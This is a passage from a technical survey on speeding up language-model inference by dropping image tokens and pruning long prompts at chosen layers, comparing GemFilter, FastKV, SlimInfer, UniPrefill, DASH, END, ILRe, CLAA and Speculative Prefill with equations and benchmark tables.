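Several methods use these findings to make models faster. VTW (visual tokens withdrawal) removes all image tokens at one layer. According to *Which Computations Drive Visual-to-Text Transfer?*, VTW chooses that layer by measuring how much the removal shifts the model's output probabilities. DyVTE instead learns to choose the removal layer for each input.

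*Which Computations Drive Visual-to-Text Transfer?* predicts the layer from its measurements of transfer. The predicted layer is the first after which the effect that still depends on the image tokens stays within 5% of the total, there and in every later layer. Calibration uses 256 groups of yes/no questions and takes less than half an hour on one graphics processor for each of the two 4B models. In four of six models, the prediction matched the earliest layer at which removing the image tokens proved safe. In the other two it was one layer too late, which sacrifices a little speed but no accuracy. The calibrated layers also worked on three other tests with short answers, where removal lowered scores by at most 1.6 points.

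*VisiPruner*'s rule adapts to the question. It first keeps only about ten image tokens, chosen by how much the last position's attention output changes without each one. It then removes these too, once they have had no measurable influence for two layers in a row. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this final removal came on average at layer 23.9 of 32 (75%). The first step lowered GQA accuracy from 62.0 to 61.3, and the final removal lowered it to 61.0.

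Both this rule and the calibration on yes/no questions use only the position that produces the first word, so they can remove the image too early for the rest of a longer answer. Freezing the image tokens is safer and saves most of the computation that deletion saves, since later layers compute only keys and values for the frozen tokens. But these stay in the KV cache, so freezing saves no memory.

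### Can image tokens skip the first layers?

The experiments so far remove image tokens from the later layers. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, removed them from the early layers instead. They trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B in which only the text passes through the first layers and the image tokens join it at a later layer.

| Image tokens enter at layer (of 32) | General questions | Reading text | Locating objects | Average of all tests |
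|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 52.7 |
| 4 | 58.7 | 36.6 | 56.4 | 53.2 |
| 5 | 58.4 | 36.7 | 56.8 | 53.3 |
| 6 | 58.0 | 36.6 | 56.0 | 52.9 |
| 8 | 57.9 | 35.9 | 52.7 | 51.9 |
| 10 | 57.0 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 51.3 |

Entry at layers 4 to 6 slightly improved the average, mainly because the models located objects better. The paper describes general performance as stable or slightly better, but the score for general questions fell by 0.7 points at layer 6. Differences this small may be due to chance in training, since each entry layer has only one result.

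These results are hard to reconcile with the large drop that Zhang and colleagues found when they blocked the question from attending to the image in the first layers of LLaVA-1.5-13B. If the first layers carry something essential, a model should not be able to skip them with so little loss.

One explanation is that the knockout disrupted the model instead of depriving it of information. In *VisiPruner*, Fan and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B by redirecting all the attention that the text gave to the image to a single image token. This kept the attention from shifting to the text, but left the model only one of the 576 patches to draw on. GQA accuracy was 61.95 without intervention.

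| Layers of 32 | Links to the image blocked | Attention redirected to one image token |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 57.41 | 61.98 |
| 1–7 | 57.18 | 61.51 |
| 9–15 | 51.73 | 49.42 |

Redirecting the attention repaired nearly all the damage in the first layers, and it hardly mattered which token received it. It repaired nothing in layers 9 to 15, so the damage there probably comes from lost information. This is the best evidence for any of the explanations. Most of the disruption came from the first layer. Blocking the image in that layer alone lowered the average over four tests and two sizes of LLaVA from 72.6 to 65.2, while blocking it in layers 2 to 7, where the opening text of the prompt could take up the attention, lowered it only to 72.1.

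Useful information could still move early despite the redirection result. The vision encoder has already mixed information between patches, so a single image token might be enough to convey the general impression of the scene that Zhang and colleagues suspected in the first stage. Using a token from an unrelated picture would rule this out. Results on MME, a broad test of perception, also hint at a real loss. When Fan and colleagues masked the image in layers 1 to 7, the model kept 61.5 on GQA, but its MME score fell from 1,507.6 to 1,411.2. The models in which the image enters late show a similar loss, with MME scores between 1,391 and 1,444.

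Training may also explain part of the puzzle. A model that never has image tokens in its first layers can learn to collect the information later, so its results are weak evidence of how the standard model works. In standard LLaVA-1.5-7B, layers 8, 10 and 11 carried most of the image's effect on yes/no answers. Image tokens that enter at layer 10 miss the first of these, yet the average score fell by only 1.4 points, so training probably moved some of the transfer to later layers. But training can't be the whole explanation, because the redirection worked on a model that had not been retrained. Even when Fan and colleagues also stopped the image tokens from attending to each other in layers 1 to 7, GQA accuracy stayed at 60.78.

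Image tokens may need so little early processing because they enter the model already resembling partly processed words. Krojer and colleagues compared them with the hidden states of words in about three million short image descriptions. Even before the first layer, image tokens mostly resembled words that had passed through several layers, often 8 to 16. This fits the late-entry results well, since the image tokens would then join the text at a layer where the two are alike. It doesn't explain the knockout result, though, because the question tokens could still take information from image tokens in the first layers whether or not those layers change the image tokens.

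The same information might also cross twice, once in the first layers and again in the middle. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, layers 6 to 14 carried 98.8% of the measured effect on yes/no answers, and a model that skips the first five layers would still have all of these. But when Zhang and colleagues blocked the first layers, the probability fell even though the middle layers were still available. A second crossing would explain why a model can do without the first layers but not why blocking them does damage, so this account must also include the disruption caused by blocking.

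Finally, the experiments used different models. The large drop came from the 13B model, but Fan and colleagues trained only the 7B model with late entry. In the 7B model, blocking the first two layers lowered accuracy by only 4.5 points, even without redirecting the attention, so the conflict may be smaller than it looks.

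## How can a model's own layers shorten a long text prompt?

Models can often drop all of an image's tokens from about the middle layers on, but dropping all of a text's tokens is riskier because some tasks need them almost up to the last layer. Methods for long texts therefore use the model's own lower layers to decide which part of the prompt to keep. In two-pass selection, the model then starts again from the first layer and reads only the chosen tokens, while with in-pass pruning it continues the same run with fewer tokens.

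### GemFilter step by step

GemFilter, which Shi and colleagues first posted in 2024, is the simplest of the two-pass methods and requires no training. For a prompt of n tokens and a model with m layers, it works like this:

1. Run the whole prompt through the first r layers.
2. In layer r, multiply the query of the prompt's last token by the key of every token, and add up the results over all heads.
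3. Replace each token's total with the average of its own total and those of the two tokens on either side.
4. Take the k tokens with the highest averages and put them back in their original order.
5. Run all m layers on these k tokens alone and generate the answer.

The total for token i in step 2 is

s(i) = Σⱼ qⱼ(n) · kⱼ(i)

where j is the head, qⱼ(n) is the query of the last token and kⱼ(i) is the key of token i. Only the last token's query counts, so by layer r this token must already contain enough information about what the question asks.

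These are products before the softmax, so one head with very large numbers can outweigh several others. Suppose one head's scaled product is 10 higher for token A than for token B, while two other heads' products are each 3 higher for B. The sum favours A by 4. If these were the only two tokens and each head applied the softmax before the sum, A would get about 1.00, 0.05 and 0.05, and B would get about 0.00, 0.95 and 0.95, so B would rank higher.

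The averaging in step 3 spreads part of a token's high score to its neighbours. In the Lyon example, if the full stop after the year scored highest, the year would also rise in the ranking.

In step 5, the model renumbers the kept tokens consecutively, so words that were 50,000 tokens apart may become neighbours. This keeps the distances between tokens short, which models usually handle better. But the model also has to make sense of fragments that weren't next to each other in the original text.

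### Why it is about 2.4 times as fast

In one example, Shi and colleagues hid a sentence in a prompt of 108,172 tokens, and GemFilter cut the prompt to 100 tokens using layer 13 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. The selection still contained the opening instruction, the hidden sentence and the question, and the model answered correctly. (Another passage of the paper gives k as 1,024 for this example, which would shorten the prompt about 106-fold instead of 1,082-fold.)

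An ordinary prefill of this prompt takes 5.85 billion products per head in each layer. Over 32 layers that makes 187 billion. GemFilter computes them in only 13 layers, which makes 76 billion. The second pass adds 5,050 per layer, or about 160,000 in total, which is negligible. The feed-forward work shrinks in almost the same proportion, so the expected speedup is

m / r = 32 / 13 ≈ 2.46

Shi and colleagues measured a speedup of 2.4 and repeated this figure when they published the method in *Findings of ACL* in July 2026. The original paper also gives 2.4 for Mistral Nemo and Phi 3.5 Mini. But the same calculation predicts only 2.1 for Mistral Nemo, whose filter layer is 19 of 40, and 1.7 for Phi 3.5 Mini, whose filter layer is 19 of 32, so the figure is most credible for Llama.

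The speedup also shrinks when k is a large part of the prompt. On LongBench, 4,096 tokens are on average 32% of the input. The feed-forward work of the two passes is then about 41% + 32% = 73% of the normal amount, so it runs only 1.4 times as fast.

GemFilter used 70% less memory than the ordinary model and 30% less than SnapKV, a method that runs a full prefill and then shrinks only the KV cache. The first pass needs only the first r layers loaded, and the second needs all the layers but very little cache. By the formula given earlier, the cache for 108,172 tokens takes about 13 GiB in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 12.5 MiB for 100 tokens.

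### GemFilter's own results

Shi and colleagues hid a sentence at different places in texts of up to 120,000 tokens for Llama and 60,000 for Mistral Nemo. With 1,024 tokens kept, GemFilter averaged 0.887 out of 1 on Llama and 0.838 on Mistral Nemo, better than both SnapKV and the full models. Independent retests have been less favourable. A shorter prompt plausibly helps here because the task needs only one sentence and the rest is a distraction.

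LongBench has more varied tasks. The table gives the average scores over 14 of them.

| Tokens kept | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Nemo | Phi 3.5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.72 | 46.36 | 34.62 |
| 4,096 | 36.09 | 46.79 | 33.35 |
| 2,048 | 35.87 | 47.11 | 31.69 |
| 1,024 | 34.50 | 45.14 | 32.74 |

Mistral Nemo's average score was slightly higher with 2,048 tokens than with the whole text, while Phi's fell by up to three points. Scores on individual tasks changed more, in both directions. With 1,024 tokens, Llama's score on questions about stories fell from 32.0 to 20.7, but its score on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, rose from 16.2 to 19.1. Its score on summarizing government reports fell from 34.5 to 30.4, in line with the earlier results on summaries. With 1,024 tokens, SnapKV scored slightly higher than GemFilter in Llama and Phi, and slightly lower in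 Mistral Nemo.

Shi and colleagues chose as the filter layer the first layer whose selected tokens included part of a hidden sentence. This test is lenient, because one token from the sentence is enough to pass. They then compared eight layers of Llama on LongBench, keeping 1,024 tokens. The last column shows results for one of the 14 tasks, in which the model must find the paragraph that a summary describes.

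| Filter layer (of 32) | Relative depth | Average | Finding a paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 23.50 | 23.01 |
| 7 | 22% | 27.47 | 50.69 |
| 12 | 38% | 28.03 | 43.06 |
| 13 | 41% | 34.50 | 92.22 |
| 14 | 44% | 34.30 | 92.17 |
| 19 | 59% | 34.12 | 94.84 |
| 25 | 78% | 33.94 | 90.59 |
| 31 | 97% | 30.04 | 58.80 |

More than half of the jump from layer 12 to layer 13 comes from that one task. Without it, the average would rise from 26.9 to 30.1. Layer 13 probably contains attention heads that are good at locating a passage, which matters much more for some tasks than for others. From layer 13 to layer 25, the choice of layer makes little difference, so filtering later mostly adds time. In Phi, filtering at layer 19 lets the full prompt skip only 41% of the layers.

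### Continuing the same run

Suppose one paragraph of a report mentions the Lyon plant and the next contains the sentence "It closed in 2019." By the middle layers, the hidden states of that sentence may already encode that "it" means the Lyon plant. If GemFilter keeps only that sentence, the second pass starts from plain word vectors and loses the information about what "it" refers to. In-pass pruning carries the hidden states forward, so a kept token can still hold information from dropped tokens.

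*FastKV* (Jo, Song and colleagues, 2025) aims to reduce the damage from dropping tokens by keeping them all until partway through the model. When Llama 3.1 8B read a text of 128K tokens, the set of 512 tokens that received the most attention changed quickly from layer to layer up to layer 15 of 32 (47%), but changed much less in later layers. FastKV therefore processes the whole prompt up to layer 15, where it scores each token by the attention it receives from the last 8 tokens, averaged over all heads. Only the highest-scoring 20% of tokens and those last 8 continue to the later layers.

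FastKV sets the size of the KV cache separately from the number of tokens passed on during prefill, so it can pass on many tokens and still keep a small cache. GemFilter controls both with a single setting, k. In FastKV, each layer selects its own cache entries to keep for generating the answer, usually 10% or 20% of them.

If 16 layers process every token and another 16 process only a fifth of them, the feed-forward work should fall to (16 + 16 × 0.2) / 32 = 60% of the original, and the attention work to (16 + 16 × 0.2²) / 32 = 52%. These correspond to speedups of 1.67 and 1.92 times. Jo and colleagues measured speedups of up to 1.82 times for prefill and up to 2.87 times for generation.

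On LongBench, Llama's average score fell from 50.2 to 49.1 with 20% of the cache kept and to 48.5 with 10%. On RULER, a set of artificial tests that includes retrieving several facts and following chains of references, the score fell from 86.0 to 75.6 with 10%. It fell further, to 73.6, with SnapKV, which shrinks only the cache, so much of this loss probably comes from the small cache. For the same reason, *TokenGate* (2026), which trains a model to choose the tokens, turns off cache pruning in its comparison with FastKV.

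Jo and colleagues also compared the final outputs with those of the full model. When selection happened in the middle or later layers, passing on hidden states gave a closer match than restarting as GemFilter does. This supports the argument about lost connections, but a close match doesn't help when irrelevant text misleads the full model, because the method then reproduces the mistake.

*StructKV* (2026) points out a weakness in both designs. A token may be important to the text as a whole but receive little attention in the one layer used for selection, and once it is dropped, later layers cannot recover it.

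### Pruning in several steps

Long, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimInfer*, prune the prompt several times without discarding the dropped tokens entirely. They start from a small experiment in which a prompt for Llama 3.1 8B contained the sentence "The price is $278". When they removed the hidden state of "278" at layer 5 of 32, the model answered "$288", but when they removed it at layer 25, the model answered correctly. They conclude that information from important tokens spreads across the whole sequence. The experiment doesn't show that it spreads that widely, because the model would also answer correctly if the number had moved only to the question or the last position.

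SlimInfer divides the prompt into blocks of 64 tokens, and each block into units of 8. It scores each unit by multiplying the unit's average key by the average query of the last 4 tokens. Each block takes the score of its highest-scoring unit, so one relevant phrase can keep a block of otherwise irrelevant text in the prompt. In Llama, the method keeps about 8,000 tokens after layer 10, 4,000 after layer 20 and 2,000 after layer 30 (31%, 63% and 94% of the depth). It moves the keys and values of dropped blocks to the computer's main memory and can bring them back if they become relevant while the model writes its answer.

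With a 32,000-token prompt, the first word of the answer came 2.53 times as fast, and the cache took 1.73 GB instead of 4 GB. LongBench scores fell only from 48.08 to 47.65, but LongBench was a mild test. If 4,096 tokens are about a third of a typical LongBench prompt, the 8,000 tokens that the first cut keeps are well over half, so this cut often removes little. It would remove about 94% of a 128K-token prompt.

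### Models with more than one kind of layer

In many newer models, only some layers use full attention, which lets every token attend to all the earlier text. In Gemma 3, five out of six attention layers cover only a window of recent tokens, and in Qwen3-Next, three out of four keep a compact running summary of the text. Dropping tokens reduces computation in every kind of layer, while methods that speed up only full attention gain little in such models because most of the computation happens in the other layers.

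*UniPrefill* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore selects tokens at each full-attention layer and lets the layers after it process only those. It measures how much attention the last 128 tokens pay to each block of 64 tokens, then keeps the smallest set of blocks that together receive at least a chosen share of this attention, usually 99%. If five blocks received 60%, 30%, 8%, 1.5% and 0.5%, it would keep the first four. If 100 blocks each received 1%, it would keep 99. The share of tokens kept thus depends on the text, while FastKV always passes on the same share.

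The paper gives two accounts of what happens next to the dropped tokens. In one passage, they rejoin the other tokens at the next full-attention layer with their old hidden states, and the method scores them again. In other passages, they stay out of all remaining layers. A later layer can correct a bad choice only in the first version.

Fan and colleagues also give a limit for the error that one selection causes at a kept position j:

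‖Δh(j)‖ ≤ (1 − p) · V

Here V is the length of the longest value vector. With p = 0.99, the change would be at most 1% of V. But the method measures p as an average over the last 128 tokens. A kept token in the middle of the text may have put most of its attention on a dropped one, and the limit does not hold for that token.

At 128K tokens, Llama 3.1 8B produced its first word 2.26 times as fast, Qwen3-Next 1.68 times as fast and Gemma 3 12B 1.49 times as fast. Average RULER scores changed by at most 1.1 points, from 90.4 to 90.5 for Llama, from 94.8 to 93.9 for Qwen and from 80.0 to 78.9 for Gemma.

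The number of query tokens seems to matter. UniPrefill's average score in Llama fell to 87.8 when it used the last 32 tokens instead of the last 128, while using 512 was hardly better than 128. GemFilter uses one query token, SlimInfer 4 and FastKV 8. Speculative Prefill, another method that McDanel and colleagues compare, first has a smaller model write a few words of the answer, then uses the queries of those words. UniPrefill also selects in the lowest layers, where attention changes most, so it may need more queries than a method that selects once in the middle layers.

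### Halting tokens that have settled

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stability Implies Redundancy*, ask which tokens have stopped changing instead of which ones the question attends to. Their method, DASH, measures the length of the update that attention adds to each token's hidden state in one layer:

Δ(i) = ‖a(i, ℓ)‖

At layer 11 of 28 (39%) in Qwen2.5-7B, the method keeps the tokens with the largest updates and removes the others from all later layers. Chen and colleagues call this halting. It differs from the freezing in earlier experiments because later layers can no longer read the halted tokens.

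They estimate the work of one layer for n tokens as

A(n) = 4nd² + 2n²d + 2ndw

where d is the length of a hidden state and w is the width of the feed-forward part. With n̂ tokens left after halting, the speedup is

28 · A(n) / [11 · A(n) + 17 · A(n̂)]

For a prompt of 16,384 tokens cut to 5,520, this gives a ratio of 1.83. The ratio rises to 2.07 at 131,072 tokens because attention takes up a larger share of the computation. It cannot exceed 28/11, or about 2.5, even if the method removes every token at layer 11.

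In tests, DASH was 1.74 times as fast as the full model. The average score fell from 48.87 to 46.76 on LongBench-E, a variant of LongBench, and from 22.69 to 19.94 on LooGLE, another long-text benchmark. The paper gives the share of removed tokens as 40% for these scores but as two thirds in its compute estimate, so the estimate may not describe the tested setting. The size of a token's update helps identify which tokens to remove, since removing random tokens instead lowered the LongBench-E score to 33.65, and removing those with the largest updates lowered it to 25.45.

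But when the document comes before the question, the causal mask prevents the question from affecting these updates. DASH would rank the words of the company report the same way whether someone asks about the Lyon plant or about last year's profits. It probably drops words that carry little meaning in any context, which would explain why it works well with moderate cuts, but it seems a poor choice for reducing 100,000 tokens to 100.

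### Judging whole segments

*END* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Early Noise Dropping, a two-pass method that selects segments instead of tokens. It splits the text into perhaps 10 segments, attaches the question to each, and runs them in parallel through the first 13 of 32 layers of Llama 3 8B. A small classifier then uses the hidden state of each segment's last token to estimate whether the segment helps with the question. The method joins the highest-scoring 30% of segments and runs the full model on them.

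The classifier needs training on 1,000 labelled examples per dataset. In Llama, around layer 13, it ranked the useful segment among the top 30% in over 95% of cases. When Jin and colleagues left out the question, this happened in only 25% to 36% of cases, about what random choice would give. A classifier on a model with random weights also did much worse, so the ability comes largely from the language model's trained weights. Classifiers trained on one set of questions and tested on another found about 90% of the useful segments, but less reliably.

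The benefit depends on how misleading the other segments are. In one artificial test, Llama had to find the password to "Jack's green wooden Benz phone" among 12 similar entries. When the wrong entries differed in only one of the five details, its accuracy rose from 7% with all segments to 68% with the method. On the harder of two sets from Natural Questions, a collection of questions with passages from Wikipedia, its F1 score rose only from 58.2 to 61.5, and on TriviaQA it fell slightly. Because the method judges each segment alone, it may also miss a segment that matters only in combination with another.

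Jin and colleagues estimate the cost of 10 segments of length L as

13/32 · (10L)² + (3L)² ≈ 49.6 L²

compared with 100 L² for a full run. This overstates the attention work, because tokens in separate segments don't attend to each other. It also leaves out the fixed cost of a second run. Measured times fell from 6.2 to 3.1 seconds for 32,000 tokens, but rose from 1.2 to 1.5 seconds for 4,000.

The classifier performed best around layers 10 to 15 in both Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, and the 8B model, which has 32. That range is 13% to 19% of the depth of the 70B model and 31% to 47% of the depth of the 8B model. Relative depth worked well for comparing two sizes of Qwen 2.5, but this result suggests it may be a poor guide to which layers of a larger model best identify relevant text. If the 70B result holds more widely, selection would take a smaller share of the model's compute in large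 models.

### Recalling text at a single layer

In GemFilter's first pass, the attention computation still grows with the square of the prompt's length. *ILRe* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by having each token in the first layers attend only to the first 4 tokens and the most recent 512 or so. At one chosen layer, the method stores keys for the entire text and compares them with the question's queries to select about 4,000 tokens. It then runs the full model on those tokens and the question.

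ILRe scores each token by the highest attention it receives from any question token in any head, whereas GemFilter sums the attention across all heads. One head that attends strongly to the right sentence is therefore enough to give its tokens high scores. ILRe also combines 48 ways of pooling scores over neighbouring tokens, because simple averaging found short hidden passages but often missed parts of longer ones.

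Liang and colleagues chose the lowest of the layers that did best on a simple retrieval test. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B that can read up to a million tokens, this was layer 3 of 32 (9%), far below GemFilter's layer 13. Taking the maximum over heads probably explains part of the difference, since a sum can hide the signal from a single good head. But a layer this low may mostly match words in the question with the same words in the text, which would be enough for the retrieval test but perhaps not for a question that uses different wording.

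On RULER, ILRe scored 84.0 at 128K tokens, while the full model scored 70.2. At a million tokens, ILRe scored 79.8 and the full model ran out of memory. ILRe processed the million tokens in under half a minute, which Liang and colleagues say is about 180 times as fast as normal.

The table lists all seven methods. The speedups come from different models, computers and text lengths, so they don't form a ranking.

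| Method | Passes | What it drops | Where it decides | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GemFilter | Two | All but the k highest-scoring tokens | Layer 13 of 32 (41%) in Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4 times as fast, 30% less memory than SnapKV |
| FastKV | One | 80% of the tokens, and separately most of the cache | Layer 15 of 32 (47%) | Prefill up to 1.82 times as fast, generation up to 2.87 times |
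| SlimInfer | One | All but 8,000, then 4,000, then 2,000 tokens | Layers 10, 20 and 30 of 32 (31%, 63%, 94%) | First word 2.53 times as fast at 32,000 tokens |
| UniPrefill | One | Blocks that together receive about 1% to 2% of the attention | Every full-attention layer | First word 1.49 to 2.26 times as fast at 128K tokens |
| DASH | One | Tokens with the smallest attention updates | Layer 11 of 28 (39%) | 1.74 times as fast |
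| Early Noise Dropping | Two | 70% of the segments | Layer 13 of 32 (41%) | About twice as fast at 32,000 tokens, slower at 4,000 |
| ILRe | Two | All but about 4,000 tokens | Layer 3 of 32 (9%) | About 180 times as fast at a million tokens |

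## How well does one layer's attention rank the tokens of a text?

Methods that shorten texts choose which tokens to keep at very different depths in the model. Their benchmark scores are a poor measure of how well they choose, because a score also depends on how many tokens the method keeps, whether it restarts the model and how hard the task is. To evaluate the ranking alone, McDanel and colleagues built a reference ranking. They let the model finish its answer, then rank the prompt's tokens by the attention they received from the answer.

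### Ranking tokens with the finished answer

McDanel and colleagues call this ranking the answer-informed oracle. The model reads the whole prompt, and the researchers store the keys of all its tokens. The model then writes its full answer, and they store the query of every answer token. Finally, they multiply each query by each key, in every layer and head. The score of prompt token i is

s(i) = (1/T) Σₜ max over ℓ and h of [ qₜ(ℓ, h) · kᵢ(ℓ, h) / √d ]

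where T is the number of answer tokens, ℓ is the layer, h is the head and d is the length of a key. A last step averages each score with those of neighbouring tokens.

Because of the maximum, one head in one layer can give a token a high score, but averaging over the answer can lower that score again. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the year in the report on the Lyon plant scores 8 with the one token that states it and 0 with the other nine. Its average is 0.8, so a heading that scores 1 with every answer token ranks higher, even though the answer would be wrong without the year.

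To compare a layer's ranking with the oracle's, the researchers use Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here dᵢ is the difference between token i's two ranks and n is the number of tokens. The result is 1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

This measure counts every token equally, but a method that keeps 10% of the tokens only needs to get the top of the ranking right. For example, a method might keep one token from a prompt of ten. If a layer swaps the oracle's top two tokens and gets the rest right, ρ is 1 − 12/990, or about 0.99, but the method keeps the wrong token. If a layer gets the top token right and reverses the other nine, ρ is 1 − 1440/990, or about −0.45, but the method keeps the right one. So a low correlation is a reason to distrust a layer, but it doesn't prove the layer would choose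 badly.

### Is attention the right yardstick?

Attention scores leave out the value vectors, so McDanel and colleagues go too far when they write that the oracle determines precisely which tokens influenced the answer. *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) found that some tokens in Mistral-7B had both high attention and large value outputs, but the overall patterns of the two differed clearly. *EpiKV* (2026) found that changes in a token's hidden state in the middle layers track its counterfactual importance (roughly, how much the result would change without it) more closely than accumulated attention does.

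The ranking also depends on how researchers combine the heads. *How Much Dense Attention is Necessary?* (2026) builds a similar oracle for each layer but averages over the heads instead of taking the maximum. The paper acknowledges that ranking tokens separately for each head might preserve different evidence.

*When to Evict, Not What to Keep* (Kang and Yoo, 2026) tested whether keeping more of the attention needed for an answer improves the answer. The tests used SnapKV to keep 128 tokens per head in Llama 3.1 8B. SnapKV spreads a token's high score to its neighbours, so it keeps tokens in runs that average 10.4 tokens. Without this spreading, the runs shrank to 1.8 tokens. The model then missed 11.5% less of the attention needed for the answer, but its average LongBench score fell by 1.73 points. Keeping more of that attention can therefore make the answer worse, probably because the model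 needs whole phrases.

Llama 3.1 8B still scored 47.83 on LongBench when it continued from layer 15 of 32 with only the oracle's top 10% of tokens, compared with 49.32 for the full model. The finished answer's attention evidently identifies most of what the model needs. But at the same keep rate, McDanel and colleagues' own method, which ranks the tokens without using the answer, scored higher than the oracle on 5 of the 16 tasks, so the oracle isn't the upper bound they describe.

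### Early layers rank poorly

The rankings that GemFilter and FastKV get from Llama 3.1 8B agree least with the oracle's in layers 0 to 4 of 32 (up to 13% of the depth). In the task-by-task results, McDanel and colleagues extend this unreliable range to layer 8 (25%). Agreement is better in later layers but fluctuates. It drops sharply around layer 10 (31%) on NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, with similar drops on three other tasks. Agreement is fairly high from layer 20 (63%) on.

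FastKV's LongBench score rose from 32.5 when it dropped tokens at layer 3 to 46.5 when it dropped them at layer 15. The score is lower at layer 3 because the ranking is worse there and because nearly all of the model's layers then run without the dropped tokens. GemFilter always reruns every layer on the chosen tokens, so its filter layer affects only which tokens are chosen. In tests by Shi and colleagues, its average score was still 11 points lower with layer 1 as the filter than with layer 13, so poor ranking alone can lower scores substantially.

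But the low layers contain more useful information than their attention scores reflect. *TokenGate* adds a small network at layer 1 of the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B and trains it together with the model on the task. The network scores each token from its hidden state. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where a question requires facts from more than one article, it chose tokens much better than FastKV's attention scores did at the same layer.

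The set-up probably helped, because the prompts put the question before the documents, so the documents' tokens could already draw on the question in layer 1. Training also made the model more tolerant of missing text. Even with randomly chosen tokens, it did better than a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Some of the advantage over FastKV may therefore come from this training rather than the choice of tokens.

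### GemFilter and FastKV under the same conditions

McDanel and colleagues also compared the methods' accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B at equal keep rates. GemFilter, FastKV and their own method, Cross-Layer Attention Aggregation (CLAA), all chose tokens at layer 15 of 32. The table gives the average LongBench scores, on which the full model scored 49.32.

| Tokens chosen by | 10% kept | 20% kept | 40% kept |
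|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 47.83 | 48.39 | 48.88 |
| CLAA | 47.13 | 48.12 | 48.72 |
| FastKV | 46.81 | 47.33 | 47.68 |
| Speculative Prefill | 41.99 | 44.57 | 46.55 |
| GemFilter | 37.59 | 42.29 | 45.11 |

In this comparison, the model processed the oracle's tokens in the same way as FastKV's. At a 10% keep rate, FastKV lost 2.5 points, and the oracle's ranking would have recovered only about 1 of them. If the oracle's ranking is the best available, the other 1.5 points were lost because the model continued with so few tokens.

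GemFilter lost 11.7 points. About a third of the total loss came from the two code-completion tasks, and on one of them its score fell from 63.4 to 22.7. Code is probably hard to continue from scattered fragments. GemFilter also did badly on RULER when it kept 40% of the tokens in 64,000-token texts. On multi-hop tasks, where the model has to follow a chain of references, it scored 58.2, compared with 86.9 for the full model and 87.2 for FastKV. Again keeping 40% of the tokens, GemFilter entirely missed a sentence (the "needle") hidden between 22% and 44% of the way through a long text.

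These results are much worse than those in the original GemFilter paper. Shi and colleagues kept 1,024 tokens, about 8% of the average LongBench prompt, and Llama lost only 2.2 points. They selected tokens at layer 13, left out the code tasks and kept a fixed number of tokens, so short prompts lost a smaller share of theirs. They also renumbered the kept tokens, while McDanel and colleagues left them with their original positions. The full model scored much lower in Shi and colleagues' tests, with 16.2 on HotpotQA compared with 56.0 in the retest. The prompts or the scoring must have differed, and a model that starts from 16.2 has fewer points to lose.

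In *FastKV*, Jo and colleagues also retested GemFilter, using its original layer 13 and keeping 10% of the tokens. It lost between 11 and 12 points on LongBench, much as it did at layer 15, so the choice of layer hardly explains that loss. But it scored 95.8 out of 100 on the hidden-sentence test. The gap between 22% and 44% may therefore be due to layer 15, or to how McDanel and colleagues implemented the method, rather than to a weakness of GemFilter in general.

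### Taking the maximum over several layers

If any single layer can fail, a method can consult several. CLAA computes FastKV's score for each token in four consecutive layers and keeps the highest:

S(i) = max of S(i, 12), S(i, 13), S(i, 14) and S(i, 15)

S(i, ℓ) is token i's score in layer ℓ. If the sentence about Lyon scores 0.02, 0.30, 0.03 and 0.04 in these layers, FastKV would rank it by the 0.04 from layer 15, while CLAA would rank it by the 0.30 from layer 13. CLAA also keeps the full KV cache for the first four layers.

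In Llama 3.1 8B, CLAA beat FastKV by 0.3 points at a 10% keep rate, 0.8 at 20% and 1.0 at 40%. CLAA scored higher with 20% of the tokens than FastKV did with 40%. Its advantage was less consistent in Mistral Nemo, where FastKV was ahead at 20% (47.38 compared with 46.99) and nearly level at 40%. Some of the gain in Llama may come from the four complete caches, because CLAA's scores fell when McDanel and colleagues shrank those too.

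Because CLAA takes the maximum across four layers, it keeps an irrelevant token if any one layer attends strongly to it. At a low keep rate, it then has to drop another token. This may be why two layers worked better than four when CLAA kept only 10% of the tokens.

The extra scoring takes less than 2% of the time to the first word. Keeping only 10% of a 10,000-token prompt cut the time to the first word from about 900 to 550 milliseconds.

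### Looking ahead with a small model

Unlike the oracle, the other methods must predict which tokens will matter for the answer without access to it. In *Speculative Prefill*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2025) improve this prediction by having a smaller draft model read the prompt and write up to eight tokens of an answer. They score the prompt's tokens almost as the oracle does, taking the maximum attention over the draft model's layers and heads and averaging over the drafted tokens. Then they divide the prompt into short chunks and give the large model only the chunks with the highest average scores.

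This makes the choice of tokens depend on the draft model rather than on any one layer. McDanel and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter draft model for Llama 3.1 8B, and the method scored 41.99 at a 10% keep rate, well below FastKV. They conclude that the small model predicts poorly what the larger one will attend to. Liu and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to choose tokens for a 70-billion-parameter one, and the average at 10% was 52.74, compared with 53.55 for the full model. The draft model was about an eighth of the large model's size in both cases, so its absolute ability probably matters more than its size relative to the large model.

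The high average partly reflects an odd result on code, where dropping 90% of the tokens raised the score from 52.3 to 63.3. Over the other five groups of tasks, the average fell from 53.8 to 50.6. The method also failed on tasks that use the whole text, such as finding the most common words in a list, where the score at 4,000 tokens fell from 99.7 to 77.9. This drop isn't a ranking error, because a tenth of a list can't show how often each word occurs in the whole list.

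The draft model must read the full prompt, so the method gives the largest speedup when the main model is far larger. With 10% of the tokens kept, a 405-billion-parameter model produced its first word up to 7.66 times as fast. In that test, Liu and colleagues used only the draft model's attention at the end of the prompt and did not have it generate any text ahead. *Cross-Family Speculative Prefill* (2026) applies the same scoring with a draft model from a different family, which would help when the main model has no small version.

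### Important tokens differ by layer and head

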